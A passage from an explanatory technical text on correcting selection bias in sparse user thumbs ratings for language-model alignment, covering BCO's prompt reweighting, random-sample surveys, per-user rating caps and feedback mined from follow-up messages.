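Jung and colleagues avoid rating probabilities altogether. Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), separates approved answers from disapproved ones by their implicit reward $r_\theta$, and reweights the thumbs-down to match the mix of prompts behind the thumbs-up. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{up}}\big[\log \sigma(r_\theta - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{down}}\Big[\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)} \log \sigma(\delta - r_\theta)\Big].$$

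Here $p^+(x)$ and $p^-(x)$ are the frequencies of prompt $x$ among thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and $\delta$ is the midpoint between the average rewards of the two groups. A small classifier estimates the ratio by predicting from the prompt alone whether a rating is positive.

In the earlier example, code answers received 45 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, and law answers received 140 and 60. Code answers make up 24% of the thumbs-up but only 8% of the thumbs-down. BCO gives each thumbs-down on a code answer a weight of 3.16 and each one on a law answer a weight of 0.82. This raises code's share of the thumbs-down to 24% as well, so the model no longer learns that answers about code are good and answers about law are bad.

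Jung and colleagues tested this on answers from UltraFeedback, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. A model with 1.6 billion parameters had a win rate against GPT-3.5 of 13.8% without the matching and 16.2% with it. When they used one classifier instead of averaging eight, the win rate was only 14.6%, so much of the benefit depended on estimating the weights well. KTO did not improve the same model on two of the three datasets.

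In another test, most thumbs-up came from one kind of prompt and most thumbs-down from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of rating, KTO made the model worse than its starting point on the prompts that had supplied the thumbs-down, while BCO still improved it.

BCO does not correct for which answers to a given prompt get rated. It assumes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differ only in their prompts, so it would give a thumbs-down on a short answer the same weight as one on a long answer to the same prompt. If dissatisfied users tend to abandon long answers without rating them, the resulting bias towards length remains. The experiments could not reveal this problem because every answer had a label. Ma and colleagues add that BCO's midpoint can drift when one kind of rating greatly outnumbers the other, and they keep a separate running average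 for each kind.

### Asking a random sample

A developer can get the missing information by choosing answers at random and asking the users who received them whether they were satisfied. Suppose 80% of the sampled answers satisfied users. Given the 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down from 1,000 answers, the rating probabilities are $8/800 = 1\%$ for satisfied users and $20/200 = 10\%$ for dissatisfied users. The developer can then weight each volunteered click by the inverse of its rating probability.

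A sample of 200 verdicts would be large enough to be useful. The satisfaction rate would be accurate to within about 5.5 points, so the ratio between the two rating probabilities would lie between roughly 7 and 15. Checking whether the ratio differs between short and long answers, or between topics, would require a separate sample for each group.

People can still ignore a request for a rating. If 1,000 users are asked and 300 respond, 240 of them satisfied, the satisfaction rate among respondents is 80%. The rate among all 1,000 could be between 24% and 94%, depending on the opinions of the other 700. If 900 respond and 80% of them are satisfied, the range is only 72% to 82%.

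Non-response is easier to correct for here than with ordinary clicks, because the developer knows whom it asked. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of consumer surveys, says the firm must have a full list of the people it invited, with the same background information on those who responded and those who did not. Everyone must also have had some chance of responding, and among people with the same background, response must not depend on opinion. If these conditions fail, the study recommends collecting better data or giving up on the correction.

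Requests for ratings also take users' time, and the ratings they produce may mean little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often do not represent any real preference, and the same could be true of users who had no opinion about an answer until a pop-up asked for one. Users who rate an answer without being asked at least cared enough to do so.

Trusted labels can improve training even when they are scarce. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combined many labels from a judge that favoured wordy summaries with a limited number of trusted ones. Its method raised the tuned model's win rate to 74.6%, from 71.8% with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels. The experiment corrected for wrong labels rather than missing ones, but a developer could use a random sample of ratings in a similar way.

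### Limiting each user's influence

A simpler measure is to cap the number of ratings per person. In the example with a minority who like long answers, suppose 1,000 users each receive 100 answers. The 100 enthusiasts leave about 500 ratings, and the other 900 leave about 180. If the developer keeps one randomly chosen rating from each person who left any, about 99 come from enthusiasts and 163 from everyone else. KTO would then favour short answers, as most users do.

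Capping each person at one rating requires no estimate of rating probabilities and prevents a few people from dominating the data. But in this example it discards more than 60% of the ratings, and enthusiasts still supply 38% of the remainder although they are 10% of users. About 82% of the other users never rate, so they are missing from the data with or without the cap. The cap also does not help if people rate only the answers that annoy them, because the one rating it keeps from each person will still be a complaint.

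### Reading follow-up messages

Users who never click a rating button may still write "thank you" or "that's wrong". *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for such reactions in 148,715 multi-turn ChatGPT conversations and found them in 12.8%, a much higher share than usually contain a thumbs rating. GPT-4 agreed reasonably well with human annotators on satisfaction but only moderately on dissatisfaction.

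Users also choose when to react. GPT-4 detected dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. Shi and colleagues infer that users are about twice as likely to comment when dissatisfied, and warn that their data may represent a minority of users. But the counts alone can't establish how likely each group is to comment, because they also depend on how many conversations satisfied the user. If 80% of all conversations had, the observed ratio of about 2.5 to 1 would mean that dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to comment.

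In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend searched a million public conversations and found an even greater imbalance, with about 15 negative reactions for each positive one.

Follow-up messages also exclude anyone who leaves after one answer, whether they got what they needed or gave up. Only 334,319 of the million conversations were long enough to contain a reaction. A long answer that covers everything may prevent a follow-up question that a short one would have prompted, so the length of an answer could affect whether there is any reaction.

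The extraction also introduces errors. In a check against manual labels, 43% of the reactions the model extracted were correct, and it found 58% of those people had marked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues still obtained a small gain from training on the extracted reactions with KTO. GPT-4 preferred the tuned model to the original pretrained model 79% of the time, compared with 78% after fine-tuning on the positive examples alone. They had discarded many negative examples to balance the two labels, but this doesn't correct for which users or conversations the examples came from.

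Some reactions should not influence a model's answers to other people. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the original recipe was not a mistake. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to sort negative reactions from real conversations. The model judged that only 47.9% should apply to every user with the same question.

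Having a language model judge the answers that nobody rated may not close these gaps, because the judge can miss faults that users notice. In a 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment, then selected cases from real conversations where only the revision with the comment had fixed the problem. A strong language-model judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time when a large model had written both, and 54% when a small model had. These figures are approximate because another language model decided which revisions had worked, and its decisions agreed only weakly with human checks. In a cleaner test with errors the researchers had planted, the judge did better, at 55% for the large model and 81% for the small one, but still often missed the fault that the comment had identified.
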